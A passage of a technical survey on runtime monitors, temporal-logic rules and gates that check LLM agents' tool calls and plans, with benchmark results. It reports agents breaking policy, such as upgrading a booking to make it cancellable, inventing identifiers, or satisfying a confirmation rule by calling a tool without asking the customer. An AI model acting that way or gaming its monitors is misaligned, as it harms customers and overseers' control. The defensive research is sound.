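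A version of the stove example has three states. In "unattended", the stove is on and the robot has been away for less than ten minutes. In "off", somebody has turned off the stove and the run ends safely. In "unsafe", the stove is still on after ten minutes. Suppose the robot left the stove on in 20 past runs and the software recorded the state once a minute. The robot returned in time in 17 runs and stayed away too long in the other three.

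| Next state after "unattended" | Times observed | Count plus one | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unattended | 77 | 78 | 0.78 |
| off | 17 | 18 | 0.18 |
| unsafe | 3 | 4 | 0.04 |

ProbGuard adds one to each count so that a possible transition doesn't get a probability of zero merely because it is missing from the sample. Let *p* be the probability of staying safe from "unattended". The robot either reaches "off" in the next minute or remains in "unattended" and faces the same odds again, so

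*p* = 0.18 + 0.78*p*, which gives *p* = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen if the threshold is 0.9, but at 0.7 it doesn't intervene however long the robot stays away.

### How early the warnings came, and at what price

ProbGuard tested the warnings on Apollo in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule, and also ran the monitor on safe drives to count false alarms.

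| Threshold | Warning time before the violation | False-alarm rate on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but at a threshold that also produced an alarm on every safe drive, so it is useless. At a threshold of 0.3, the only one without false alarms, four of the seven warnings came at least six seconds ahead, which is enough time to brake. The other three came less than a second ahead. The shortest, at 0.01 seconds, would arrive after the violation because the check took about 0.1 seconds.

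REDriver, an earlier system that uses the robustness of STL formulas, gave warnings in all seven scenarios at its most sensitive setting. ProbGuard's warnings at 0.3 came earlier than REDriver's in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The researchers don't give false-alarm rates for REDriver, so it is unclear which system is better overall.

The ProbGuard evaluation also measured what happened after an intervention in household tasks from SafeAgentBench. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. ProbGuard either halted the task or added a warning to the model's prompt that stated the rule, the current state and the estimated risk.

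| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, lowering their rate by 38 percentage points, but it also lowered the completion rate by 49 points. The warning balanced safety and completion much better, although the model could ignore it and 14% of runs were still unsafe. A later section covers how agents can finish their tasks after a block.

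These tests don't show whether prediction is better than AgentSpec's trigger rules. The researchers report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens than AgentSpec for household tasks, but they don't compare the two systems' unsafe rates on the same tasks.

The threshold matters so much that choosing it by hand is risky. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues) calibrates an alarm threshold with a statistical method called risk control, though its monitor checks a model's text rather than its actions.

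### What the estimate assumes

A Markov chain's predictions depend only on the current state. In the three-state example, the estimate is 0.82 whether the robot has been away for one minute or nine, although the danger is greater after nine. The stove model in the ProbGuard paper has the same weakness, because its only proposition about time is whether the limit has passed. Splitting "unattended" into several states by elapsed time would fix this, but each state would then have fewer observations. For traffic rules with deadlines, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so the chain tracks the time left.

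The estimate also needs enough past runs. If the robot in the example had returned in time in 19 of the 20 runs, the estimate would rise to 20/22, or 0.91, and ProbGuard would no longer intervene at a threshold of 0.9. The researchers prove that with enough data the estimate is probably close to the true value. For 95% confidence that it is within 0.1, they would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. They used 30 per scenario or task, so the proof doesn't cover the models they tested.

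Finally, future runs have to resemble past ones. Engineers who replace the language model also have to record new runs, because a different model may leave the stove on more often. The Simplex design doesn't require this step when engineers replace the untrusted controller. ProbGuard gives up this advantage in exchange for earlier warnings.

### Prediction with a temporal-logic monitor

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adds prediction to an LTL monitor without learning a model from past runs. Its system, TRAC, uses progression instead of an automaton, rewriting the formula after each step to leave only what is still required. For example, "eventually pick up the parcel and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down" once the robot has picked up the parcel. If the formula reduces to "false", the agent has broken the rule. Engineers can read the remaining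 formula and add a rule during a run without rebuilding an automaton.

To predict violations, TRAC has the agent's own model generate several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiments. It runs the monitor on each one and counts how many break a rule. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot is in the corridor and has not disinfected. If it enters the ward too early in three of five continuations, the estimated risk is 60%. TRAC intervenes if the risk reaches a chosen threshold, in one of three ways:

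- Resampling generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Injection adds the remaining formula, in English, to the model's prompt.
- Switching takes the next action from another model. In the experiments this was the same model with a prompt that contained only the rules and not the task.

This method uses the whole history, so it avoids the Markov assumption. But it needs extra model calls at every step, whereas ProbGuard can calculate its probabilities in advance and look them up. The sampled continuations contain no new observations, because the model generates each action without the results of the earlier ones. TRAC can therefore predict that the robot will try to enter the ward, but not that a nurse will step into its path.

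Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three text-based simulations: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and mixing paints. The rules included delivering one package before another and looking around after entering a room. The agents received the rules in their prompts at every step but still broke some. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. An engineer would still have to find out which intervention works for a given agent. The team also excluded models so capable that they rarely broke the rules.

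The monitor's verdicts are correct if the labels are correct. When language models labelled the events, 98% to 99% of their labels were correct in the science simulation but only 77% to 79% in the delivery simulation. Even so, using small models to label events and TRAC to check their order found violations more reliably than having much larger models judge the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues used TRAC with perfect labels to define the correct answers, which is reasonable for rules written in LTL.

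In a separate test, models had to say whether one event followed another in a long list. Smaller models made more mistakes once about ten steps separated the events, and the strongest models tested made more mistakes when the formula was more complicated. This is a reason not to rely on AgentSpec's self-examination for rules about the order of events, which need a record of earlier steps.

TRAC's interventions make violations rarer but don't prevent all of them. After an intervention, the agent carries out the replacement action even if it breaks a rule, and the monitor records the violation afterwards. Preventing the violation would require a gate that also checks the replacement before it runs.

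## Ordering rules for tool calls and whole plans

A shop's customer-service agent can safely read an order once it has confirmed who is asking. If it reads the order first, it may tell a stranger what the customer bought.

Like the hospital's ban on entering a ward before disinfecting, a rule for tool calls must check earlier events as well as the current one. It must also check the data in the calls. If the rule used only a single proposition, *identified*, an agent that had confirmed one customer's identity could then read anybody's order. The rule must compare the person the agent has identified with the owner of the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that makes this comparison before each call.

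### A "before" rule with data in it

A "before" rule in Agent-C names two tools and the conditions that link them. Before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, and:

- the lookup must have found a user,
- that user must own the order,
- the order must exist.

The shop's policy also accepts a name and postcode, which the full specification covers with a second rule of the same form.

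Agent-C stores a trace with one entry per tool call. Each entry contains the tool, its inputs, its output and the facts that Agent-C read from the database just before the call. The tools' developers supply small read-only functions for fetching these facts, such as one that returns the owner of an order.

One test shows why the rule needs these queries. A customer correctly identified herself as Sophia Hernandez, then asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order. An agent guarded by AgentSpec rules confirmed her identity and read the order without checking who owned it. Agent-C refused the call because its query returned the other customer's ID.

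### What the solver tests

To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". Leaving out the condition that the order exists, the rule becomes:

∀*t* (*reads_order*(*t*) → ∃*t*′ < *t* (*finds_user*(*t*′) ∧ *user*(*t*′) = *owner*(*t*)))

Whenever the agent reads an order, it must have found the order's owner at an earlier step.

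Suppose a customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a camera, and the model immediately proposes to read her order as step 0. The formula requires an earlier step, and nothing the agent does later can supply one. The SMT solver Z3 therefore finds that no continuation of the trace satisfies the rules, and Agent-C refuses the call. If the model looks up Sofia's email first, the lookup is step 0 and reading the order is step 1. The user matches the order's owner, so Z3 finds a valid continuation and Agent-C allows the call.

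Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a continuation. It therefore refuses a call that would complete a bad prefix, and it also refuses when the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer.

"After" rules require a later call. For example, an agent must close every file it opens. Agent-C checks these rules when the model tries to finish, by adding an end marker to the trace. If a required call is still missing, the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules, but their theorem does not cover sessions that end in error. Safety Chip instead prevents the robot from stopping until it has done everything the rules still require.

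The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the database during the session. If an employee transfers an order to another account between the query and the call, the check will have used the wrong owner.

### Regenerating a refused call

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. With an open model, other software can read these probabilities and discard part of the output. The token-level version of Agent-C has the model write the tool's name first and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards only that argument. Once the call is complete, it queries the database and runs the solver. After a refusal, Agent-C returns to the tool's name and makes the refused choice less likely, so that the model writes a different call.

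Providers of closed models do not reveal all these probabilities, so for those models the call-level version waits for a complete call and runs the same test. If the call fails, this version has to resend the whole conversation to the model to get another call. In both versions, if the model runs out of attempts, an error message replaces the call, and the model receives it on its next turn.

Both versions use the same test, so they give the same guarantee, but the token-level version wastes less computation. Kamath and colleagues ran both on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the retail tasks, the token-level version generated 359 tokens per agent run, compared with 600 for the call-level version. It also completed more tasks, 42.1% compared with 36.5%.

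### What the 100% is measured against

The main tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 34 hostile tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. Conformance is the share of tasks whose finished trace follows the policy. They call the safe success rate "utility".

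Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The December 2025 version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The conference version gives lower figures, 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The conference figures are probably the right ones, because they match the averages over the 165 ordinary tasks in the detailed results. They represent a gain of about five tasks for each model.

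| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance | Claude Sonnet 4.5, utility | GPT-5, conformance | GPT-5, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Retail, hostile | 23.5% → 100% | – | 70.6% → 100% | – |
| Airline, hostile | 47.1% → 100% | – | 78.4% → 100% | – |

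Both models are old now. Without Agent-C, both conformed about 86% of the time on the ordinary tasks, so Claude's lower overall figure comes from the hostile tasks.

The 100% refers to the policy as the researchers formalized it, applied to a record of tool calls. Like Safety Chip's 100%, it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The drop in harm to zero that Kamath and colleagues report follows from the 100%, because they count a task as harmful only if the agent violated the policy. Utility is more informative because τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task.

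The formulas can also be weaker than the policy. Some changes require the customer's explicit confirmation, which the trace records when the model calls a tool named *action_confirmed*. The model can therefore satisfy the formula by calling this tool without asking the customer. Ferrando's framework avoids this problem by accepting approval only from a trusted step outside the model. The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the printed formula tests only whether the payment method's ID contains "gift_card".

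Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail specification, and report that it scored 100% on the ordinary tasks, as the hand-written one did. But Claude's rule for reading a customer's profile, as printed in the paper, accepts any successful user lookup. It omits the hand-written rule's requirement that the profile belong to the user the agent has just looked up, so an agent could identify one customer and then read another's profile. Tests with honest customers would rarely expose this.

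With the open model Qwen3-32B, Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. On ordinary retail tasks without a guard, conformance was 38% and utility was 26%. DynaGuard raised conformance to 77% but lowered utility to 10%. AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and 37% utility, and Agent-C reached 100% and 53%. On airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, 38.7% compared with 35.8%. Part of the gap in conformance may come from how the researchers wrote AgentSpec's rules, which could also have queried the database because their conditions can run any code. Agent-C's checks and retries increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

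### One specification for scoring, blocking and training

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules, written in a similar first-order temporal logic, to score finished traces, block calls during a run and train models.

The score is the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies. If the rules for call order, number of calls and exact arguments have weights 4, 3 and 1, a trace that breaks only the ordering rule scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. During a run, AgentLTL can enforce only rules that have bad prefixes, which are partial traces that already break the rule whatever calls follow. It checks a rule such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" only after the run ends.

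Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, using tools that do simple arithmetic and have names like *tool_a*. The most common problem was calling tools in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Checking only the final answers would have missed nearly all of these errors.

They then tried two ways of blocking. The milder one refuses a bad call and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. This raised the average score for five of the seven models, for example from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models rarely overrode a rule this way, but because they can, the milder setting cannot guarantee compliance. The stricter setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Three of the seven models scored lower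 with it than with no blocking, probably because ending a run early leaves required calls undone.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with the score as half of the reward. The other half depended on the final answer and on how closely the trace matched a reference trace. On workflow patterns missing from the training data, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. The experiment does not separate the score's effect from that of the rest of the reward. The trained model still broke rules, so it would need a gate.

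When training, blocking and measurement use one specification, they all apply the same rules. But a mistake in the specification also affects all three, and evaluators cannot detect it from the score.

### Allowed at every step, with no safe way to finish

A check can approve each call correctly and still let the agent reach a point where it cannot finish without breaking a rule. Suppose an airline has two rules:

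- After cancelling a booking, the agent must refund the customer before it finishes.
- The agent may issue a refund only if it has read the price from the booking.

The airline's system sometimes cannot return the price of a cancelled booking. A customer asks the agent to cancel, and the agent does so straight away.

| Proposed step | Refund after cancelling | Price before refund | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
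| identify the customer | nothing owed | no refund yet | allow |
| cancel the booking | refund owed, can still follow | no refund yet | allow |
| read the booking (result: price unavailable) | refund owed, can still follow | no refund yet | allow |
| issue the refund | – | broken, no price | refuse |
| finish | broken, no refund | – | refuse |

The first three verdicts are correct under the rules, but the customer now has neither a booking nor a refund. The mistake was cancelling before reading the price, and a check that tests only whether the next step violates a rule would not flag it.

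Agent-C's solver looks further ahead than such a check by testing whether any continuation satisfies all the rules together. If the second rule required the agent to read the price before cancelling, the solver would reject the cancellation, because the agent would then owe a refund it could never issue. Safety Chip's combined automaton catches conflicts between rules in the same way. But in the original example, the rules allow a continuation in which the agent reads a price and issues the refund. The solver has no information about what the airline's system will return, so it approves the cancellation.

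### A plan proved before the first call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, add this information and check the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The planner, a language model, writes the plan as a guarded transition system. This is a flowchart in which each arrow performs at most one action and may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the agent to follow it. One plan for cancelling a flight booking is:

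| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | read the booking | age |
| age | calculate the hours since booking | decide |
| decide | none | cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise refused |
| cancel | cancel the booking | done |

"Done" and "refused" are final states. The plan has two branches, and the agent learns which one to follow only when it has the booking's age.

Each tool has a contract with a precondition, which must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which will be true of the output. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. Soteria uses the postconditions to work out what the agent can rely on in each state. In the "cancel" state, the agent can rely on the booking being at most 24 hours old, because it can only get there through the guard that checks the booking's age.

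Soteria then turns the requirements into statements for Dafny, a program that proves properties of software. Dafny must prove that every call meets its tool's precondition and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the guards were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", for instance, a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither, and the agent could not continue. Dafny must also prove that every path to a final state follows the airline's policy. The proof logs the calls on each path and records which outputs each value depends on, so a rule can forbid the agent from inventing a refund amount.

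The plan in the table fails the last test because the policy requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not flown any part of the booking, and the path through "cancel" contains no such check. Soteria reports the broken rule to the planner, which adds the check and submits the plan again, with up to eight retries in the main tests. The proof covers every possible booking age, which trying the plan on a few examples would not.

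In the refund example, suppose the contract for reading a booking allows the output to be either a price or "unavailable". Dafny rejects a plan that cancels first, because the path on which the price is unavailable ends with a cancellation and no refund. A plan that reads the price first and cancels only if there is one satisfies both rules on every path.

Soteria breaks complicated tasks into sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds. It verifies each sub-plan once and reuses it. The proof of the larger plan needs only each sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans and 38 of 60 plans without them.

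### The monitor during execution

A proof about a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. In its normal mode, Soteria shows the agent the rest of the plan but lets it choose any tool, so it can handle a small extra request, such as looking up a second booking. A monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The monitor evaluates the rules directly on the recorded calls, without a solver, so it takes very little time compared with the language model. After a refusal, the agent can return to the plan for another step.

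One of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The proof covers this rule on every path of the plan, but if the agent departs from the plan, the monitor checks for a missing read only when the task ends. Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

### How much the proof adds

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guards, including AgentSpec. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, while the highest conformance among the other methods was 93%. The table gives the safe success rate of the best other method, followed by Soteria's.

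| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

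| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, safe success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan barely reduced violations, because the agent could still depart from it. The monitor eliminated them and brought the largest gain in safe success. The experiment has no result for the monitor with an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place.

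Some of the gain in safe success comes simply from having a plan. In the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with 100% when it had Soteria's plan, which named the change.

The main results come from one run per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. Soteria again had no violations, but its average safe success rate was 50.8% against AgentSpec's 48.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard. Soteria more than halved the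 cost of Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan.

As with Agent-C, the 100% refers to a formal version of the policies, here 98 formulas. A language model drafted the formulas and the researchers checked them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. The researchers also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the final set partly reflects errors found in these same tasks.

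Even the corrected formulas can miss policy violations. In one run without a guard, the agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria's eligibility rule requires only that the agent has read the booking and found it to be business class, so an agent could satisfy the rule by reading the booking again after the upgrade.

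### When a contract is wrong or the prover does not finish

The proof relies on each tool behaving as its contract describes. Suppose the airline's contract wrongly stated that reading a booking always returns a price. Dafny would then treat a missing price as impossible and accept the plan that cancels first. During execution, the monitor would detect that the output contradicted the contract and abort the task, but the agent would already have cancelled the booking.

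Other errors can't be detected from the tool's output. For example, the tool that checks whether the customer has flown might ignore flights from the past few hours. For a customer who has just flown, it would return "no flights flown", which is a valid output, so both the proof and the monitor would accept the cancellation. The experiment would count this run as conforming, because the policy formula refers to the tool's output, not to the flight itself.

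If Dafny cannot prove a plan within its limit of 10 seconds per state, the plan may be unsafe or merely hard to prove. When the retries run out, Soteria's normal mode continues with the plan that came closest to full verification and warns the agent about the unproved rules. The monitor still blocks any call that would immediately break a rule. But the agent no longer has the advance check on later steps, so it could again cancel a booking before finding that it has no price to refund. The strict mode would not run the plan, which is safer if a wrong step is hard to undo.

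### A language model's review of a plan

A system can use temporal logic without proving anything about the plan. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to translate a household task into LTL, and a program called Spot checks the formula's syntax. No program tests whether the robot's plan satisfies the formula. Instead, a language model reviews the plan a few actions at a time, with the formula's propositions in its prompt. It can keep, move or remove an action, or add a missing one.

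The example task is to heat water, add tea and serve it. The formula is F *heat_water* ∧ F *add_tea* ∧ F *serve*, which requires all three actions but sets no order. A robot that served the cup first and heated the water last would satisfy the formula, so detecting the wrong order depends on the language model's general knowledge. That general knowledge is also the method's strength, because the model can use it to detect that the cup has no tea in it even if no rule mentions this.

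Grigorev and colleagues compared corrected plans for household tasks with reference plans. With Claude as the reviewer, the plans had 9.47 ordering errors on average. The average was 9.80 without the LTL step and 16.48 without the language model's review, so nearly all the improvement came from the review. The corrected plans still lacked about ten actions from the reference plan, hardly fewer than before. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a task can have more than one good plan.

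A language model's review of a plan can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but its approval doesn't guarantee anything about the plan. Dafny's proof covers every path through the plan, but only for the rules and contracts given to Dafny. An engineer could use both by having the language model suggest corrections and Dafny check the corrected plan before the agent starts.

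## What happens after an action is blocked

When Dafny rejects a plan, the agent has not started yet, so the planner can safely try again. Blocking an action in the middle of a task can leave a robot moving or a customer's transaction half finished. The system needs a fallback for the blocked action, and doing nothing is not always the safest one.

### Five responses in three situations

After blocking an action, a system can stop, ask a person, tell the model why the action was blocked and let it try again, execute the safe command closest to the blocked one, or switch to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture. The table shows how these responses apply to a robot arm carrying a heavy part, a car on a motorway and an update to a shop's database.

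| Response | Robot arm | Car | Database update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | safe if the brakes hold the part, but not if the arm is pinning someone's hand | other traffic may hit a car that stops in its lane | safe before the first change, but not halfway through |
| Ask a person | works while the arm can hold still | usually too slow | works if the record doesn't change in the meantime |
| Retry with the reason | works while the arm can hold still | needs a safe command to follow until the model answers | usually works, because the refused call changed nothing |
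| Nearest safe command | move more slowly or further from the person | slow down slightly or leave a larger gap | sometimes possible, for example a refund to a different card |
| Backup controller | put the part down on a clear surface | slow down in lane, then pull onto the hard shoulder | undo the unfinished changes |

Stopping is safe only if the system is safe once it has stopped, which is often true for tool calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that blocking a call never adds a violation of a safety property. But suppose a shop charges a customer's card and the monitor then blocks the call that records the order. The rule that every charge must lead to an order is a liveness property, so the proof doesn't cover it. A database transaction prevents half-finished updates because its changes take effect completely or not at all, but it cannot undo a card payment or an email.

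Asking a person and retrying both take time, so a moving car needs another safe response while it waits. Asking also requires someone who can approve the action. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on agents that had no way to get approval for changes. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

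Sankar and colleagues also built a program that corrects a blocked software call, much as a barrier-function filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the program changes the 70 to 40 and proves in Lean that the policy permits the new call. The researchers tested the program on 1,613 recorded refusals. Only 252 were due to a wrong value in the call, and the program found a permitted correction for 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections would have directed a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped.

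### Safe success rate

A guard that blocks every action has a perfect safety record, but the system it checks completes no tasks. The safe success rate, the share of all tasks completed correctly and without a violation, measures both safety and usefulness.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 60 correctly, stays safe in 50, and does both in 30:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
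| Correct | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not correct | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The safe success rate is 30/100, or 30%. It has to be counted task by task, because 60 correct tasks and 50 safe ones could overlap in anywhere from 10 to 50 tasks.

Suppose an agent without a guard completes 30 of 100 tasks safely and another 30 unsafely. A guard that blocks every unsafe action makes all 100 tasks safe, but if the agent gives up after each block, the 30 unsafe successes become failures and the safe success rate stays at 30%. If the agent instead finds a safe way to finish 12 of those 30 tasks, the rate rises to 42%.

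*OSGuard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, uses the same principle. An agent asked to delete the YouTube history fails if it also deletes unrelated history.

### The verifier-tax study

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured safe success on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. They ran each task three times with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the model called tools directly. In two others, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that approved or rejected each proposal. The table compares direct tool calls with the version whose verifier had the company's policy rules in its prompt.

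| Model and tasks | Success, direct | Success, verifier | Safe success, direct | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The study is known for finding that a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, a figure that applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks. Agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task set and agent version. These rates were already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause them. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title.

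The agents used unsafe routes even without a verifier, although Dantas and colleagues, in their survey, attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The most common unsafe route was to rely on made-up identifiers instead of getting them from the customer or the database, which happened in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. Under its prompt, the verifier had to approve every lookup, including those based on made-up identifiers.

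The 94% figure probably excludes most of these cases. If the verifier had caught 94% of them, it would have refused about 16 for each one that got through, for a total of thousands more refusals than the whole study recorded.

After three rejections in a row, the verifier let the last rejected proposal through anyway. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, so it hardly affected the results. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated the study.

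### Gates that raised task success

Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short programs, which they call gates, to an agent for the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Each gate reads the database before the agent changes it and applies one kind of rule:

- The booking must be eligible for cancellation.
- A baggage change must follow the baggage allowance.
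- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before changing it.

| Model | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated test | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

These models are old now, and the researchers did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test. However, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain. With a separately written set of rules for the same airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%.

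The gates helped because the airline's software carries out forbidden changes without an error message. If a customer lies about when they booked, the agent may cancel a booking that the policy protects. The run then fails because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. When a gate refuses the cancellation, the booking stays in place, and the agent can still succeed if it makes no other mistake. In one task with a deceptive customer, the agent succeeded in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

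A gate adds little when the tool behind it makes the same check. Reddy and colleagues also tested gates on eight retail tasks, where the software already rejects many forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

A correct refusal doesn't guarantee recovery. In one airline task, GPT-4o-mini kept running into the same gate and failed all five runs.

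### Why the two studies differ

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from scoring. Sah and colleagues report safe success, while Reddy and colleagues report success judged by the final database. An agent can break a rule and still leave the database correct. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 unguarded retail runs in which the agent accessed product data before confirming the customer's identity, and 13 of them received full marks. An unexplained difference remains even when both studies are scored by plain success, since the verifier changed the rate by between −3.4 and +0.6 percentage points, while the gates raised it by 10 to 12 points.

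Feedback is unlikely to be the reason, because the model received the reason for a refusal in both studies. It does help somewhat. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench with and without explanations:

| Guard | Task success | Refused actions later completed properly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | – |
| Refusal without a reason | 68.9% | 5.5% |
| Refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 9.1% |

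The difference in task success between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance, but the improvement in recoveries probably isn't. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a smaller test with one model, in which agents completed the task after 50.0% of refusals that came with a reason and 34.9% of those that came with no message. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a retry that also keeps the results of earlier steps, so the agent only has to revise the refused call.

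In both studies, a refused change left the database as it was, so they don't differ in reversibility either. Blocking can raise success partly because an agent often cannot undo a forbidden change after making it.

Model strength is a more plausible explanation, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded 29.6% of the time without gates, close to the 22.7% and 28.7% of the two models in the verifier study's airline tasks. A weak model can therefore benefit from blocking. Stronger models do succeed more often after a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that 76.5% of airline runs and 82.4% of retail runs with a refusal still succeeded. But these rates are only about five points below the models' overall success with the guard. In the verifier study, runs whose only setbacks were refusals succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no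 setbacks. That study's low recovery rates therefore seem to reflect how rarely its models succeeded at all.

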